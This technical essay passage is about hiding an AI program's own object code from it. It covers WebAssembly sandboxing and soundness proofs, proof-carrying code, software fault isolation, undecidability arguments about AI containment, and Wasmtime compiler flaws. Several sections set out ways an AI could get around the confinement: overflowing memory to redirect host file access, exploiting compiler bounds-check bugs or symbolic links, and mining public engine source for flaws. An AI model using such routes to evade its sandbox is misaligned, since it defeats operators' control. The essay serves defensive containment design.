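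Suppose the engine has placed the module's object code at machine addresses 0x1000 to 0x1FFF, as in the earlier example, and its linear memory at 0x500000. Linear memory comes in pages of 65,536 bytes, and this module has one, so its valid addresses run from 0 to 0xFFFF. WebAssembly treats every address as an offset into linear memory, so when the program loads four bytes from address 0x1234, the engine reads from machine address 0x501234. To reach the object code, the program would need an address about five million bytes below zero, but WebAssembly addresses are never negative.

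The bad table index no longer lets the program read its code either. With the table at address 0x8000 of linear memory, entry −7,027 is still at 0x1234, so the program reads the wrong bytes, but they are bytes of its own data. The last address from which this program can load four bytes is 0xFFFC. If it tries to load them from a higher address, the engine stops it with an error called a trap.

An attacker cannot use overflow to get around the check if the engine follows the standard. A load instruction can contain a fixed offset, which the engine adds to the address that the program supplies. With the address 0xFFFFFFFF and the offset 0x1235, a 32-bit addition would wrap around to 0x1234. The standard requires the engine to use the full sum, 0x100001234, which is out of bounds.

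WebAssembly's *Security* documentation describes compiled code as "immutable and not observable at runtime", and gives this as one reason attackers can't hijack a program's control flow by injecting instructions. The documentation addresses outsiders who exploit bugs in honest programs, but the restriction applies to every module, including one whose author wants it to read itself. Unlike protection keys, it therefore doesn't need the program's cooperation.

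### Type soundness for one load

The documentation's statement describes the design. The mathematical result behind it is type soundness, a theorem that programs accepted by the type checker never perform the operations the type system rules out. The proof usually has two parts, progress and preservation. Both refer to a configuration, a snapshot of the running program containing the memory and other shared state, the local variables and the instructions still to run.

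Watt states them for WebAssembly roughly as follows:

- **Preservation:** if a configuration has a type and takes one step, the new configuration has the same type.
- **Progress:** a configuration with a type is either finished, with a list of values as its result, or it has trapped, or it can take another step.

A configuration's type lists the types of the values it will leave behind if it finishes. Together, the two properties mean that a program that starts with a type can never get stuck in a state for which the standard has no rule. Each step leads to another configuration with a type, and every such configuration has finished, has trapped or can take another step.

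The instruction i32.const 0x1234 pushes an address onto the stack, and i32.load reads four bytes from that address. The type checker gives the first instruction the type [] → [i32] because it takes nothing from the stack and leaves an integer. The second has the type [i32] → [i32] because it takes an address and leaves the value found there. The first instruction's output matches the second's input, so the pair has the type [] → [i32].

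If linear memory holds the bytes 07 00 00 00 at 0x1234, the next step replaces both instructions with i32.const 7. The new instruction also has the type [] → [i32], as preservation requires. The program is finished because it has reached a value, which progress allows.

With the address 0xFFFD, the last of the four bytes would fall just outside the memory. The rule for this case replaces both instructions with a trap. The type system accepts a trap in place of a value of any type, so preservation holds again. If the address were a floating-point number, neither rule would apply and the program would be stuck, but the type checker rejects such a program before it starts.

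The soundness theorem establishes that a program never reads its code only when combined with the definition of the load. In Watt's model, the shared state has separate parts for functions, tables, memories and global variables, and a load takes its bytes from a memory. A call does look up a function, but the next step runs the function's body, and the program never gets it as a value. Soundness adds that a well-typed program stays within these rules for as long as it runs. In a stuck state, an engine would have no rule to follow, and a programmer could not predict what it would do next, as with C's undefined operations.

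### Which version the proofs cover

Watt wrote the first complete soundness proof for WebAssembly in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). The development has about 11,000 lines, about 700 of which define the language. It also includes a type checker and an interpreter, both proved to follow the definition.

The work found three errors in the draft standard. A trap inside nested blocks could get stuck instead of ending the program, which broke progress. The typing rule for "return" accepted the instruction outside any function. The conditions on functions supplied from outside the module were too weak, so a function could meet them and still crash a well-typed program. The standard's editors fixed all three. A carefully specified language can therefore lack the guarantee until someone completes the proof, even if its designers believe the type system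 is sound.

Watt's model began after the engine had read the module's file and set up its memory. *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0*, published in 2021, describes two proofs, WasmCert-Isabelle and WasmCert-Coq, that cover the set-up phase for the first official version of the standard. WasmCert-Coq, which uses the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), also models how an engine decodes the file.

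The WebAssembly standard has kept changing, and the proofs have lagged behind it. In March 2025, Rossberg wrote that both versions of WasmCert covered most of WebAssembly 2.0. *Utilising and Scaling the WebAssembly Semantics* (Ahmed, Rossberg and colleagues), a report on a seminar held that June, describes the Rocq version as covering 2.0 and one later feature, tail calls. According to the project's own list of completed work, however, the 2.0 update excludes the SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once, and some new numeric operations. In October, Kalkauskas (2025) presented the Isabelle version's move to 2.0 in *Updating WasmCert-Isabelle to WebAssembly 2.0*. The move required substantial changes to the soundness proof, even though the additions in 2.0 were smaller than some of those then planned for 3.0.

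Researchers had to translate each new edition of the standard into the proof assistant's language by hand, and a mistake could leave them with a correct proof about a slightly different language. SpecTec, a tool that the WebAssembly community voted to adopt in March 2025, removes this step. An author writes each rule once, in a plain text notation, and the tool generates the standard's formulas and English prose, an interpreter, and definitions for Rocq. According to Rossberg, the developers found numerous errors in the standard's hand-written prose while building SpecTec, and the generated interpreter passes all the official tests that apply to it. The interpreter still relied on older software to decode and type-check modules, so those tests checked only the rules for execution.

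Rossberg reported that the soundness of WebAssembly 1.0 could already be proved from SpecTec's definitions. A later, undated project page from Imperial College London extends this to version 2.0.

By then the standard was a version ahead. The project's announcement of 17 September, WebAssembly (2025), presents version 3.0 as the first edition produced with SpecTec and notes that most major browsers already ship it. heise online's *Wasm 3 brings 64-bit address space and garbage collection* lists the main additions, including larger addresses, several memories in one module, exceptions and objects that the engine frees automatically. None of the proofs above covers all of 3.0. The additions include no instruction that lets a program read its code, and a load now specifies which memory it reads. But most of the errors Watt found were in how features interact, so a designer who wants the theorem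 to apply should restrict modules to the features that the proofs cover.

### Why soundness is weaker than noninterference

WebAssembly could be given a new instruction, code.load, that takes an integer k and returns byte k of the module's own code, or traps if k is too large. Its type would be [i32] → [i32], the same as an ordinary load. It would always have a next step, either returning an integer or trapping. The soundness proof would therefore still hold with one more case added, even though any program could use the instruction to copy out its own code.

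Soundness therefore permits self-inspection as long as the results have the right types. The current standard excludes it only by having no instruction for it, and the soundness proof would still hold if such an instruction were added. Soundness is also a property of a single run of one program, while noninterference compares two runs.

WebAssembly's floating-point arithmetic illustrates the difference. A calculation such as zero divided by zero gives the value NaN, "not a number", which many different bit patterns can represent. Watt lists the choice of pattern as one of only two ways a program can behave unpredictably without outside influence. The other is a request for more memory, which the engine may refuse. A program can copy a NaN's bits into an integer and inspect them. If two engines choose different patterns, the program can use the bits to identify which engine compiled it, and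 Out(c1, x) differs from Out(c2, x) although both engines follow the standard.

A malicious or very strange engine could even fill the free bits of a NaN with pieces of the module's object code. Every result would still have the right type, so the soundness theorem would still hold. The earlier example of a variable without an initial value had the same weakness. Version 3.0 offers optional stricter rules that fix the value of those bits, and a designer who wants noninterference has reason to require them.

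Researchers who want noninterference for WebAssembly have therefore built separate tools. *Wanilla* (2025) is an automatic analysis that attaches a security label to each value in a program. The result of an addition gets a label that reflects both inputs. The label of a branch condition spreads to what the program does next, because even a constant can reveal a secret if the program stores it only when the secret is 1. The labels apply to data on the stack, in variables and in memory, so someone would have to adapt the method to treat the module's code as the secret.

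The natural theorem for code would be that an engine's choice of object code never affects what a module computes. A proof of it has to cover the compiler that makes the object code. In a talk that Ahmed and colleagues include, the engineer Chris Fallin said that once a compiler turns WebAssembly into native code, the guarantees "are only as strong as the compiler's".

### Escape hatches and foreign functions

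Many typed languages include an escape hatch, a feature that suspends the type system's guarantees. Programmers need one to write device drivers, call the operating system or make a critical loop faster. In Rust, programmers mark such code with the word "unsafe". An ordinary Rust program can convert the function double to an address, but it needs an unsafe block to read the bytes there. Inside that block, it can load from 0x1234 and read its own object code, unless the operating system has made the code unreadable.

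A Rust programmer can tell the compiler to reject unsafe blocks, but the setting applies to one package at a time. Most programs use many packages written by others, as well as a standard library that contains unsafe code. Standard ML's definition provides no way to bypass the type system, but SML/NJ, one of its compilers, adds a module named Unsafe with a function that lets a program treat a value of any type as a value of any other type. A guarantee based on the definition holds only for programs that don't use this module.

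A foreign function is one written in another language, usually C, that a program calls as if it were its own. The type checker uses the function's declared type, such as int -> int, but cannot check that the C code matches it. The C code runs in the same address space and can read everything the process can read. Python's ctypes library lets a program read memory this way without the programmer writing any C. The call ctypes.string_at(0x1234, 4) returns the four bytes at address 0x1234 if the kernel allows the read. A designer who relies on the type system would have to keep the AI from using such libraries and from writing new ones.

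WebAssembly confines the unsafe features of the languages that compile to it. An unsafe block in a Rust program becomes ordinary WebAssembly loads and stores, which can still reach only linear memory. The same is true of C's pointer manipulation and of foreign functions, if the foreign code is also inside the module. WebAssembly is therefore a stronger barrier than a source language, because it restricts the compiled program regardless of what the source code contains.

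WebAssembly hides only code that the engine runs directly. People also compile interpreters, including Python's, to WebAssembly. The module's hidden code is then the interpreter, and the Python program is data in linear memory. The Python program can print its bytecode without breaking any WebAssembly rule. Before claiming that a system cannot read its own code, a designer has to find out whether the engine runs that code directly or an interpreter inside the module does.

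### Functions supplied by the host

A WebAssembly module can open a file, send a message or read the clock only by calling functions supplied by its host, the browser or other program that runs the engine. The module's file has to list every function it imports, with its type. An operator can read this list before running the module and refuse anything suspicious. A native program, by contrast, can attempt any system call at any time, so the kernel has to block each of the routes described earlier, from mprotect to ptrace.

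The list offers little protection if the operator grants too much access. *WebAssembly and Security* (Perrone and Romano, 2024) describes WASI, a standard set of host functions that includes access to files, clocks and the web. A module that can open files in the directory containing its own .wasm file can read its code there. In a browser, a module that can make web requests could download another copy of itself from the site it came from. Lehmann and colleagues mention hosts that let modules run shell commands, which could let a module do almost anything its user can.

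The soundness theorem permits all this, because Watt's proof allows a host function to change linear memory in any way, though not the function table or the list of global variables. A host function could therefore copy the module's entire code into linear memory. The module could then read the copy with ordinary loads, and progress and preservation would hold at every step. An operator has to work out what each import could return, since a harmless-looking type such as i32 → i32 doesn't show where the integer comes from.

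### Memory errors inside linear memory

The engine checks that a load or store stays inside linear memory, but not that it stays inside the intended variable. A C program that writes past the end of an array can therefore overwrite the data after it. Lehmann and colleagues found that such overflows are sometimes easier to exploit in WebAssembly than in native code. Linear memory has no gaps that would stop a long overflow and no read-only pages, so an attacker can overwrite even text declared constant. The compilers they examined also left out the guard values that native compilers place on the stack to detect overflows.

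They measured how often the conditions for an attack occur in real modules and standard test programs. A third of all functions kept data on the unprotected stack in linear memory. Half of all functions could be reached by an indirect call that takes its table index from linear memory. By changing that index, an attacker can make the program call a different function in the table that has the right type.

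An attacker who controls all of linear memory still can't read the code with a load instruction, but may be able to misuse a host function that the operator considered safe. Suppose a module can read files and its author wrote it to open only "settings.txt". The name is a string in linear memory, so an overflow could change it to the name of the module's own file. An AI that supplies the module's input could carry out this attack without having written any of the module. The operator should therefore assume that the module could call an imported host function with any arguments, and have the host refuse to open the module's file.

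## Proof-carrying code and checkers for machine code

WebAssembly keeps a program from reading its own code only if the engine's compiler puts the right bounds checks into the object code. A host that doesn't want to rely on the compiler can examine the object code before running it. The host has to establish that no load can reach the program's code on any input, which is difficult if the program's author has tried to hide such a load.

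In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a formal proof that it obeys the host's rules. The host only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one because each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

### From policy to proof

The host may be an operating system's kernel or any other system that runs code from strangers. The scheme has four steps:

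1. The host publishes a safety policy. It covers what each instruction may do, what the host guarantees about registers and memory when it starts the program, and which rules of logic a proof may use.
2. The author runs a formula generator, which combines the object code and the policy into one logical formula. If the formula is true, the program can't break the policy.
3. The author finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the object code.
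4. The host runs the same generator on the object code it received, and a small checker tests whether the proof is a valid proof of that formula. If it is, the host runs the program without further checks. Otherwise it refuses the program.

The host doesn't have to trust the code's author, because it computes the formula itself. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula usually changes and the proof no longer proves it. If the altered program still passes, it also obeys the policy. A digital signature is weaker because it only establishes who sent the code, and people can sign unsafe programs.

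The policy describes an imaginary processor that works like the real one, except that it tests the address before every load or store and gets stuck if the policy forbids the access. The program's author proves that the program never gets stuck on this processor. All the tests would then succeed, so the real processor can leave them out and still behave in the same way. Watt's soundness theorem for WebAssembly also rules out getting stuck, but it covers every well-typed program, whereas proof-carrying code needs a separate proof for each program.

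### A formula for the load

A policy that keeps the example program from reading its code could allow a four-byte load from address r only if all four bytes are inside the data region, which means 0x8000 ≤ r ≤ 0x8FFC. A full policy would also need rules for stores, jumps and calls to the host.

If the program performs the load without any check, and the host guarantees nothing about r, the formula is:

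For every r, 0x8000 ≤ r ≤ 0x8FFC.

This is false, for instance when r is 0x1234. If the rules of logic are sound, nobody can prove it, and the host refuses the program. The author can fix this with a bounds check:

```
1  if r < 0x8000, go to 4
2  if r > 0x8FFC, go to 4
3  load four bytes from address r
4  return
```

The generator starts at the end and works out what has to be true just before each instruction. Line 4 requires nothing, and line 3 requires 0x8000 ≤ r ≤ 0x8FFC. The program gets from line 2 to the load only if r ≤ 0x8FFC, so line 2 requires the load's condition only in that case. Line 1 adds a similar assumption, and the result is:

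For every r, if r ≥ 0x8000 and r ≤ 0x8FFC, then 0x8000 ≤ r ≤ 0x8FFC.

The proof combines the two assumptions in one step. When r is 0x1234, r ≥ 0x8000 is false, so the formula still holds and the program skips the load.

The scheme also catches a check that is almost right. Suppose the program looks up entry i of its table, and the programmer only checks that i ≤ 1,023. The formula is then true only if every such i gives an address in the data region. It is false because the index −7,027 passes the check but gives an address outside that region.

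Some programs don't need a check. If the host guarantees that r is 0x8010 when the program starts, the author can use this fact to prove that the load is safe.

The rules of logic have to match the processor's arithmetic. A 64-bit register holds numbers below 2^64, and larger sums wrap around to small ones. If the host's rules used ordinary arithmetic, the host might accept a proof about an address that the program never computes. Necula and Lee therefore included rules for arithmetic that wraps around.

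The generator can't work backwards through an unknown number of repetitions, so for each loop the author has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every repetition, such as 0 ≤ i ≤ 1,023. Proving the formula then requires showing that the invariant holds when the loop starts and that each repetition preserves it, which can't be done if the invariant is false.

### The packet-filter experiments

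Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that applications install in the kernel to select the network packets they want. Their policy let a filter read the current packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, but write only to the scratch memory. It also allowed only forward jumps, so every filter had to finish. The aim was to protect the kernel, but the policy also prevented any filter that passed the check from reading its own code, which was in neither the packet nor the scratch memory.

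They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for a 175-MHz DEC Alpha processor. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are standard network protocols.

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
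| TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

A proof was about three times as large as the code it covered. The researchers' theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, and sometimes they had to add a fact about arithmetic to it first.

On a recording of 200,000 packets, the filters ran about ten times as fast as filters for the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), an interpreter that checks each access at run time. This comparison overstates the benefit of the proofs, because BPF also spends time on interpretation. In a fairer test, the filters with proofs were about 25% faster than the same hand-written assembly code with run-time checks added. The TCP filter made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, and after 28,000 compared with the run-time checks. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000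 packets is about half a minute of traffic.

These programs were tiny and had no loops. Necula and Lee also tried a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop. The host checked its proof in 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand. They considered this the main obstacle to automatic proofs for assembly programs. They warned that a proof can grow exponentially with the size of the program, although none of theirs did.

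Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applies the scheme to foreign functions, which a Standard ML compiler has to accept on trust. Its example is an assembly routine that adds up the numbers in an ML list. The policy includes facts about how the compiler stores its data, for instance that a list is either empty or the address of a cell that the program may read. Proving a load safe requires showing that its address came from such a value. A function's object code is not a list cell, so a proof under this policy rules out reading it.

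### Reducing what the host has to trust

Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C. They wrote proofs in a small typed language, designed so that a proof is valid if it passes the type checker. But the host also relies on the formula generator and the policy's description of the processor. If the generator omitted the condition for one kind of load, a program could use that load to read its own code and still come with a valid proof. An AI that wrote both the program and the proof could search for such an omission.

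Linux has had this problem with eBPF, a descendant of BPF that lets users add small programs to the kernel. eBPF programs carry no proof, so the kernel analyses each one itself, which requires a large and complicated verifier. Attackers have used errors in the verifier to access arbitrary kernel memory, and most Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs.

Foundational proof-carrying code removes the formula generator from the trusted computing base. The host describes the processor's instructions in logic, as a relation between the machine's state before and after each step. For the example program, the author has to prove that no sequence of steps from a permitted starting state includes a load outside the data region. The author can still use a generator or a type system to organise the proof, but has to prove its rules from the description of the processor. The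 host then has to trust only the description, the policy, the basic axioms and the checker, but the proofs are harder to write. Other researchers kept the generator and proved its method sound in Isabelle.

Typed assembly language makes the evidence easier to produce, because a compiler can generate it. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a blog post by a former doctoral student of Necula's, distinguishes certified compilers, which are proved correct once, from certifying compilers, which produce new evidence with each program. A certifying compiler can do this by preserving the source program's types down to assembly language.

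Each block of typed assembly code starts with the types of the values in the registers. Suppose they are:

```
r1: address of an array of 1,024 integers
r2: integer
r3: address of code that expects an integer in r2
```

The program may load an array entry through r1. It may not use r2 as an address, even if r2 contains 0x1234, because r2 is typed as an integer. It may jump to the address in r3 but not load from it. A checker can verify all this in one pass without relying on the compiler to be correct.

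The type system can accept only some programs. The type of r1 gives the length of the array, but the type of r2 doesn't show whether its value is a valid index. The program therefore needs a run-time check before it uses r2 to select an entry, unless the language has more precise types for integers. The host also has to trust the type system, but foundational proof-carrying code can remove this assumption too, because the typing rules can be proved from the description of the processor.

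### Rewriting the address

Software fault isolation makes the load safe without a proof for each program. A tool inserts instructions that force every address into the allowed region. For the example program, it replaces the address r with:

0x8000 OR (r AND 0x0FFC)

AND and OR work on individual bits. The AND keeps ten bits of r and clears the rest, which leaves a multiple of four between 0 and 0x0FFC. The OR then moves the address into the data region. If r is 0x1234, the AND gives 0x0234 and the OR gives 0x8234, so the program reads four bytes of its data instead of its code. If r is 0x8010, the result is still 0x8010.

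A program that uses a bad address gets the wrong data instead of an error. A correct program can also get wrong data if it loads from an address that isn't a multiple of four, since 0x8011, for example, becomes 0x8010.

The formula for the rewritten load is true for every r, so the technique also works with proof-carrying code. Necula and Lee added such instructions to their packet filters and proved the modified filters safe under a slightly looser policy. The proofs were about as large as before and took about as long to check.

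A hostile program could try to jump straight to the load and skip the instructions that correct the address. The original technique, published in 1993, was for processors whose instructions all have the same length. It reserves a register for corrected addresses and lets only the inserted instructions change it, so the program gains nothing by jumping to the load.

Instructions on Intel-compatible processors vary in length, and a program can jump into the middle of one. For example, the bytes B8 8B 03 C3 90 put a constant in the EAX register. If the program jumps to the second byte, the processor executes 8B 03, a load from the address in the EBX register. A tool that decodes the code from the start would miss this load.

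PittSFIeld, a system from MIT, prevents this by dividing the code into 16-byte chunks. It adds do-nothing instructions so that no instruction crosses a chunk boundary, and it forces every computed jump to land at the start of a chunk. It puts each instruction that fixes an address in the same chunk as the instruction that uses that address, so the program can't skip the first and jump straight to the second.

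The host doesn't have to trust the tool that rewrites the program, because a separate verifier checks the rewritten program just before it runs. *A Machine-Checked Safety Proof for a CISC-Compatible SFI Technique* (McCamant, 2006) uses the proof assistant ACL2 to show that a program accepted by this verifier can't perform an unsafe operation. The proof covers a simplified model with only twelve kinds of instruction and 256 bytes of code, whereas the real system allows 16 megabytes by default.

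RockSalt, from 2012, is a verified checker for Google's Native Client, which ran machine code from websites in the Chrome browser. Its developers described a much larger part of the Intel instruction set in Coq and generated most of the checker from that description. VeriWasm, from 2021, checks the machine code that a compiler produces from WebAssembly, so it can catch a compiler that leaves out a bounds check. Its developers proved the method sound.

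### Confining writes but not reads

Software fault isolation doesn't always restrict reads. People often use it to stop a faulty component from damaging the rest of a system, which only requires confining the component's writes and jumps. Leaving reads unchecked is also faster. Necula and Lee describe the slowdown as relatively small if the inserted instructions check only writes, but as much as 20% if they also check reads and the program often interacts with other components.

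The example program could read all of its code in a sandbox that confines only writes, because the tool would leave the load from 0x1234 unchanged. McCamant's theorem would still hold if a program used such loads to read its own code. In his model, an operation is unsafe if it writes to a forbidden address, jumps to one or uses an unknown instruction. One of the twelve kinds of instruction loads from a fixed address, and the model lets it read any address.

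Confining a program's reads hides its code only if the allowed region excludes the code. A sandbox that covered addresses 0x0000 to 0xFFFF would protect other programs' memory, but code stored at 0x1234 would still be readable. VeriWasm has to check reads because a WebAssembly load must stay inside linear memory. Native Client limited reads and writes with the processor's memory segments, so a program could read its code only if the data segment included it. Before relying on a verified sandbox to hide code, a designer should check that the theorem includes a condition on loads and that the permitted addresses exclude the code.

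### Rice's theorem

A common objection to any such guarantee is that no algorithm can determine what programs will do. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it outputs only prime numbers. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it does.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever reads its own code. Rice's theorem doesn't directly show this, because two programs can compute the same thing although only one of them reads its own code, but the usual proof still works. For any program T, we can write a new program that simulates T without reading its own code, then loads from 0x1234, an address in its code, if the simulation ends. The new program reads its own code exactly when T stops. An algorithm that could detect such reads in every program could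 therefore decide whether any program stops, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable for them in principle. But Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that a machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, far too many to check.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the same argument to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They replaced the load with an action that harms humans and concluded that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will cause harm. They also assumed that a superintelligent AI could run any program on any input. From this they concluded that no algorithm could solve the problem of containing it. Their 2016 preprint called containment impossible in principle. The published version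 limits the claim to "total containment" and adds that approximate solutions may be possible, with a small but positive error rate.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. It compared this with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. It also suggested that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

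For memory protection, even that restriction is unnecessary. A proof checker only has to check whether a particular proof is valid, which takes a finite number of steps. If there is no valid proof, it rejects the program without determining whether the program is safe. A verifier for software fault isolation checks that every load uses an address restricted by the inserted instructions. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to such structural properties, although he considers them irrelevant to alignment because safety depends on behaviour. In this case the structure does limit behaviour, because a program whose loads are all restricted in this way can't read its own code.

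Software fault isolation restricts how a program accesses memory, but not what it can compute within that memory. An AI could simulate any program that fits in its data region, and every load would still go through the inserted instructions. The technique therefore avoids the objection of Alfonseca and colleagues, who reject formal verification because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would need a fully general programming language.

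Their argument depends on defining containment as a strategy that blocks the AI when it would do harm and otherwise lets it act. A checker that may reject harmless programs doesn't meet this definition, but it can still reject every harmful one. The objection is stronger against a checker for harm in general, because nobody knows how to write "harms humans" as a formula about registers and memory, or which instructions to insert to prevent it.

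### The cost of refusing programs

A checker refuses some safe programs. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and load from 0x1234 only if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program never reads its code, but nobody can prove this without proving the conjecture. In Gumbau Mezquita's terms, no verifier for general programs can be sound (reject every unsafe program), complete (accept every safe one) and tractable (do both in a reasonable time), and proof-carrying code gives up completeness.

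When the checker refuses a memory access, the programmer can usually get around it by adding a bounds check or fixing the address before the load. In the search program, the checker would then accept the load without any proof of the conjecture. A safe program whose loads all use multiples of four would give the same results as before, but more slowly. The refusal therefore makes the program somewhat slower and gives the programmer more work, but it doesn't prevent anyone from computing a particular result.

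Melo and colleagues propose a similar repair for an AI's outputs. A judge function checks each output, and the system replaces any that fail with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output passes, but the default may not be a useful answer. The method also works only if the AI is certain to finish running. Someone must also write the judge function, which Melo and colleagues consider the main difficulty.

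Some programmers find a verifier's refusals too burdensome even for small programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (2025) presents a replacement for eBPF that has no separate verifier, partly because eBPF is hard to use. Programmers write their extensions in safe Rust, and a small run-time system handles what is hard to check in advance, such as whether a program will stop. The kernel relies on the Rust compiler to enforce the language's rules.

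An AI whose code changes would need a new proof for each version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next modification of itself, and he concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. A host can keep running the old version until the new one arrives with a valid proof, so it doesn't have to predict whether the property will survive. But the host has to control every way of making new code executable, and the AI can't change faster than someone can produce the proofs.

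An AI that isn't allowed to read its code also can't write the proof for that code, because the formula to be proved comes from the object code. The AI's makers or their compiler would have to produce the proof. The makers would also have to keep the proof from the AI, because the proof contains information about the instructions.

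## Compilers, runtimes and operating systems beneath the proof

A host that checks a proof about object code doesn't have to trust the compiler, but few hosts check such proofs. Most WebAssembly hosts compile a module with the engine's compiler and run the output. If the compiler translates a load incorrectly, the module may be able to read its own code despite Watt's soundness theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover the engine's library code or the operating system, and an error in either can expose the module's code.

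### An address below zero

Cranelift, now the default compiler of the Wasmtime engine, once had an error that fits the example program almost exactly. Fastly, a company that runs its customers' WebAssembly modules on its servers, found it in 2021. Fastly's *Prevent Wasm Compiler Bugs Early* explains that the company's engine made no bounds checks at run time. A 32-bit address can't reach more than 4 GiB past the start of linear memory, so the engine reserved more than that for each module. It left unmapped pages between these regions, and a stray load from one of those pages would end the program.

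To find the machine address, the compiled code must widen the 32-bit WebAssembly address to 64 bits by filling the upper half with zeros, then add it to the 64-bit start of linear memory. Fastly's *Memory access due to code generation flaw in Cranelift module* traces an error in this widening to programs that ran short of registers and temporarily kept an address on the stack. When such a program loaded the address back, Cranelift's code could fill the upper half with copies of the top bit, which is how processors widen negative numbers. An address of 0x80000000 or more then became negative, and a module could reach up to 2 GiB before the start of its memory.

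The WebAssembly module described earlier had its object code at machine address 0x1000 and its linear memory at 0x500000. A load from WebAssembly address 0xFFB01234 should go to 0x100001234, far outside the module's memory, and trap. With the error, it goes to 0x1234, inside the object code, because the processor adds −5,238,220 instead of 4,289,729,076. The module would be valid WebAssembly, yet it would read four bytes of its own object code unless the kernel had made that code execute-only.

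Fastly noticed the error because a module from a researcher at KTH, a university in Stockholm, behaved strangely. The company checked the modules on its servers, found none built to exploit the error, and recompiled them all.

### The advisories of 9 April 2026

Five years later, Wasmtime's developers fixed 12 security flaws in one day. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), from the Bytecode Alliance, which maintains the engine, reports that a user came across one of them in ordinary use and that the developers found the other 11 during a three-week search with language models. Their agents read the source code for likely errors and tried to confirm each one by building an input that triggered it. The search turned up nothing new after the second week. The project had published a third as many advisories in all of 2025.

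Six of the 11 flaws were in the engine's two compilers, with two in Cranelift and four in Winch, a newer compiler used only if the operator selects it. Each compiler had one flaw rated critical, and either flaw could let a module reach the host's memory.

The critical flaw in Cranelift affected loads with explicit bounds checks. The advisory, which JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* reproduces, describes "two diverging computations for the same address". A 64-bit Arm processor can compute an address as part of a load, by shifting an index left and adding it to a starting address. Cranelift uses this combined instruction when the program's shift matches the instruction's. But it discarded the wrong bits of the program's shift amount before comparing the two, so it sometimes used the instruction for a program that needed a different shift. The load then used the wrong address, while the bounds check still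 used the correct one.

In the four-line program from the discussion of proof-carrying code, lines 1 and 2 check r and line 3 loads from r. An error of this kind makes line 3 load from some other address, s. For example, the program might check 0x8010, which is inside the data region, and then load from 0x1234. The proof that r is in the data region is still valid, but it doesn't show that s is. A host that generated its formula from the object code would have caught the error, because the formula would require s to be in the data region, and nothing in the program establishes that.

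The flaw could only affect a host that met three conditions:

- It ran Cranelift on a 64-bit Arm processor.
- It allowed modules to use 64-bit linear memories, which Wasmtime does by default.
- Its operator had switched off Wasmtime's mitigations for Spectre, a family of attacks on the guesses processors make to save time.

Turning off signals-based traps, another Wasmtime setting, also turns off the Spectre mitigations. These mitigations defend against a different attack, but when they are on, Cranelift doesn't generate the faulty kind of load, so hosts with default settings were safe.

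Researchers had formally verified the rules Cranelift uses to choose instructions and published the work at peer-reviewed conferences. But nobody had updated their model to include the changes in Wasmtime 32.0.0, which introduced the flaw. When the developers updated the model, the verification flagged the error the language models had found. They now plan to run it on every change to the rules. WasmCert similarly lags behind the WebAssembly standard.

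*Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) lists the flaws by severity. Several rated moderate only let a module crash its host, while two that leaked data got the lowest rating. An operator who wants to keep object code secret might rank the leaks above the crashes, since a crash reveals little about the code and even a small leak of host memory might include some of it.

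Wasmtime's source code is public. An AI that can't read its own code could still know the engine's code from its training, or get a copy, and search it for flaws as the developers did.

### Later flaws in 2026

The project's next two announcements were shorter. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (Crichton, 2026) lists one flaw, rated moderate, which let an oversized table crash the host. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) lists a flaw rated high, which let a module empty files that it had permission only to read.

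More serious flaws followed in the autumn. stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance*, a list based on the US government's vulnerability database, describes the October flaws below, and OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) reports the December one.

| Published | Cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | The file library mishandled some symbolic links on macOS and on Linux kernels that lack a newer call for opening files | A module that could write to one directory could read and write every file open to the host |
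| 22 October | The engine copied three unused bytes with each directory entry | A module received leftover host memory |
| 23 October | Cranelift's internal numbering overflowed on very large functions | Wrong object code and an escape from the sandbox, on any processor |
| 23 October | Cranelift on 64-bit Arm got a branch wrong in jump tables with more than about 256,000 targets | A module could jump to other code at an offset it controlled |
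| 4 December | Jump distances overflowed at the ends of their ranges | OffSeq gives only a score, 9.8 out of 10 |

The flaw with symbolic links would have given a module the simplest way to read its own code. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file or directory. Through such a link, a module could read its own .wasm file if the host could read it, even if the operator had kept that file out of the directories the module was allowed to use.

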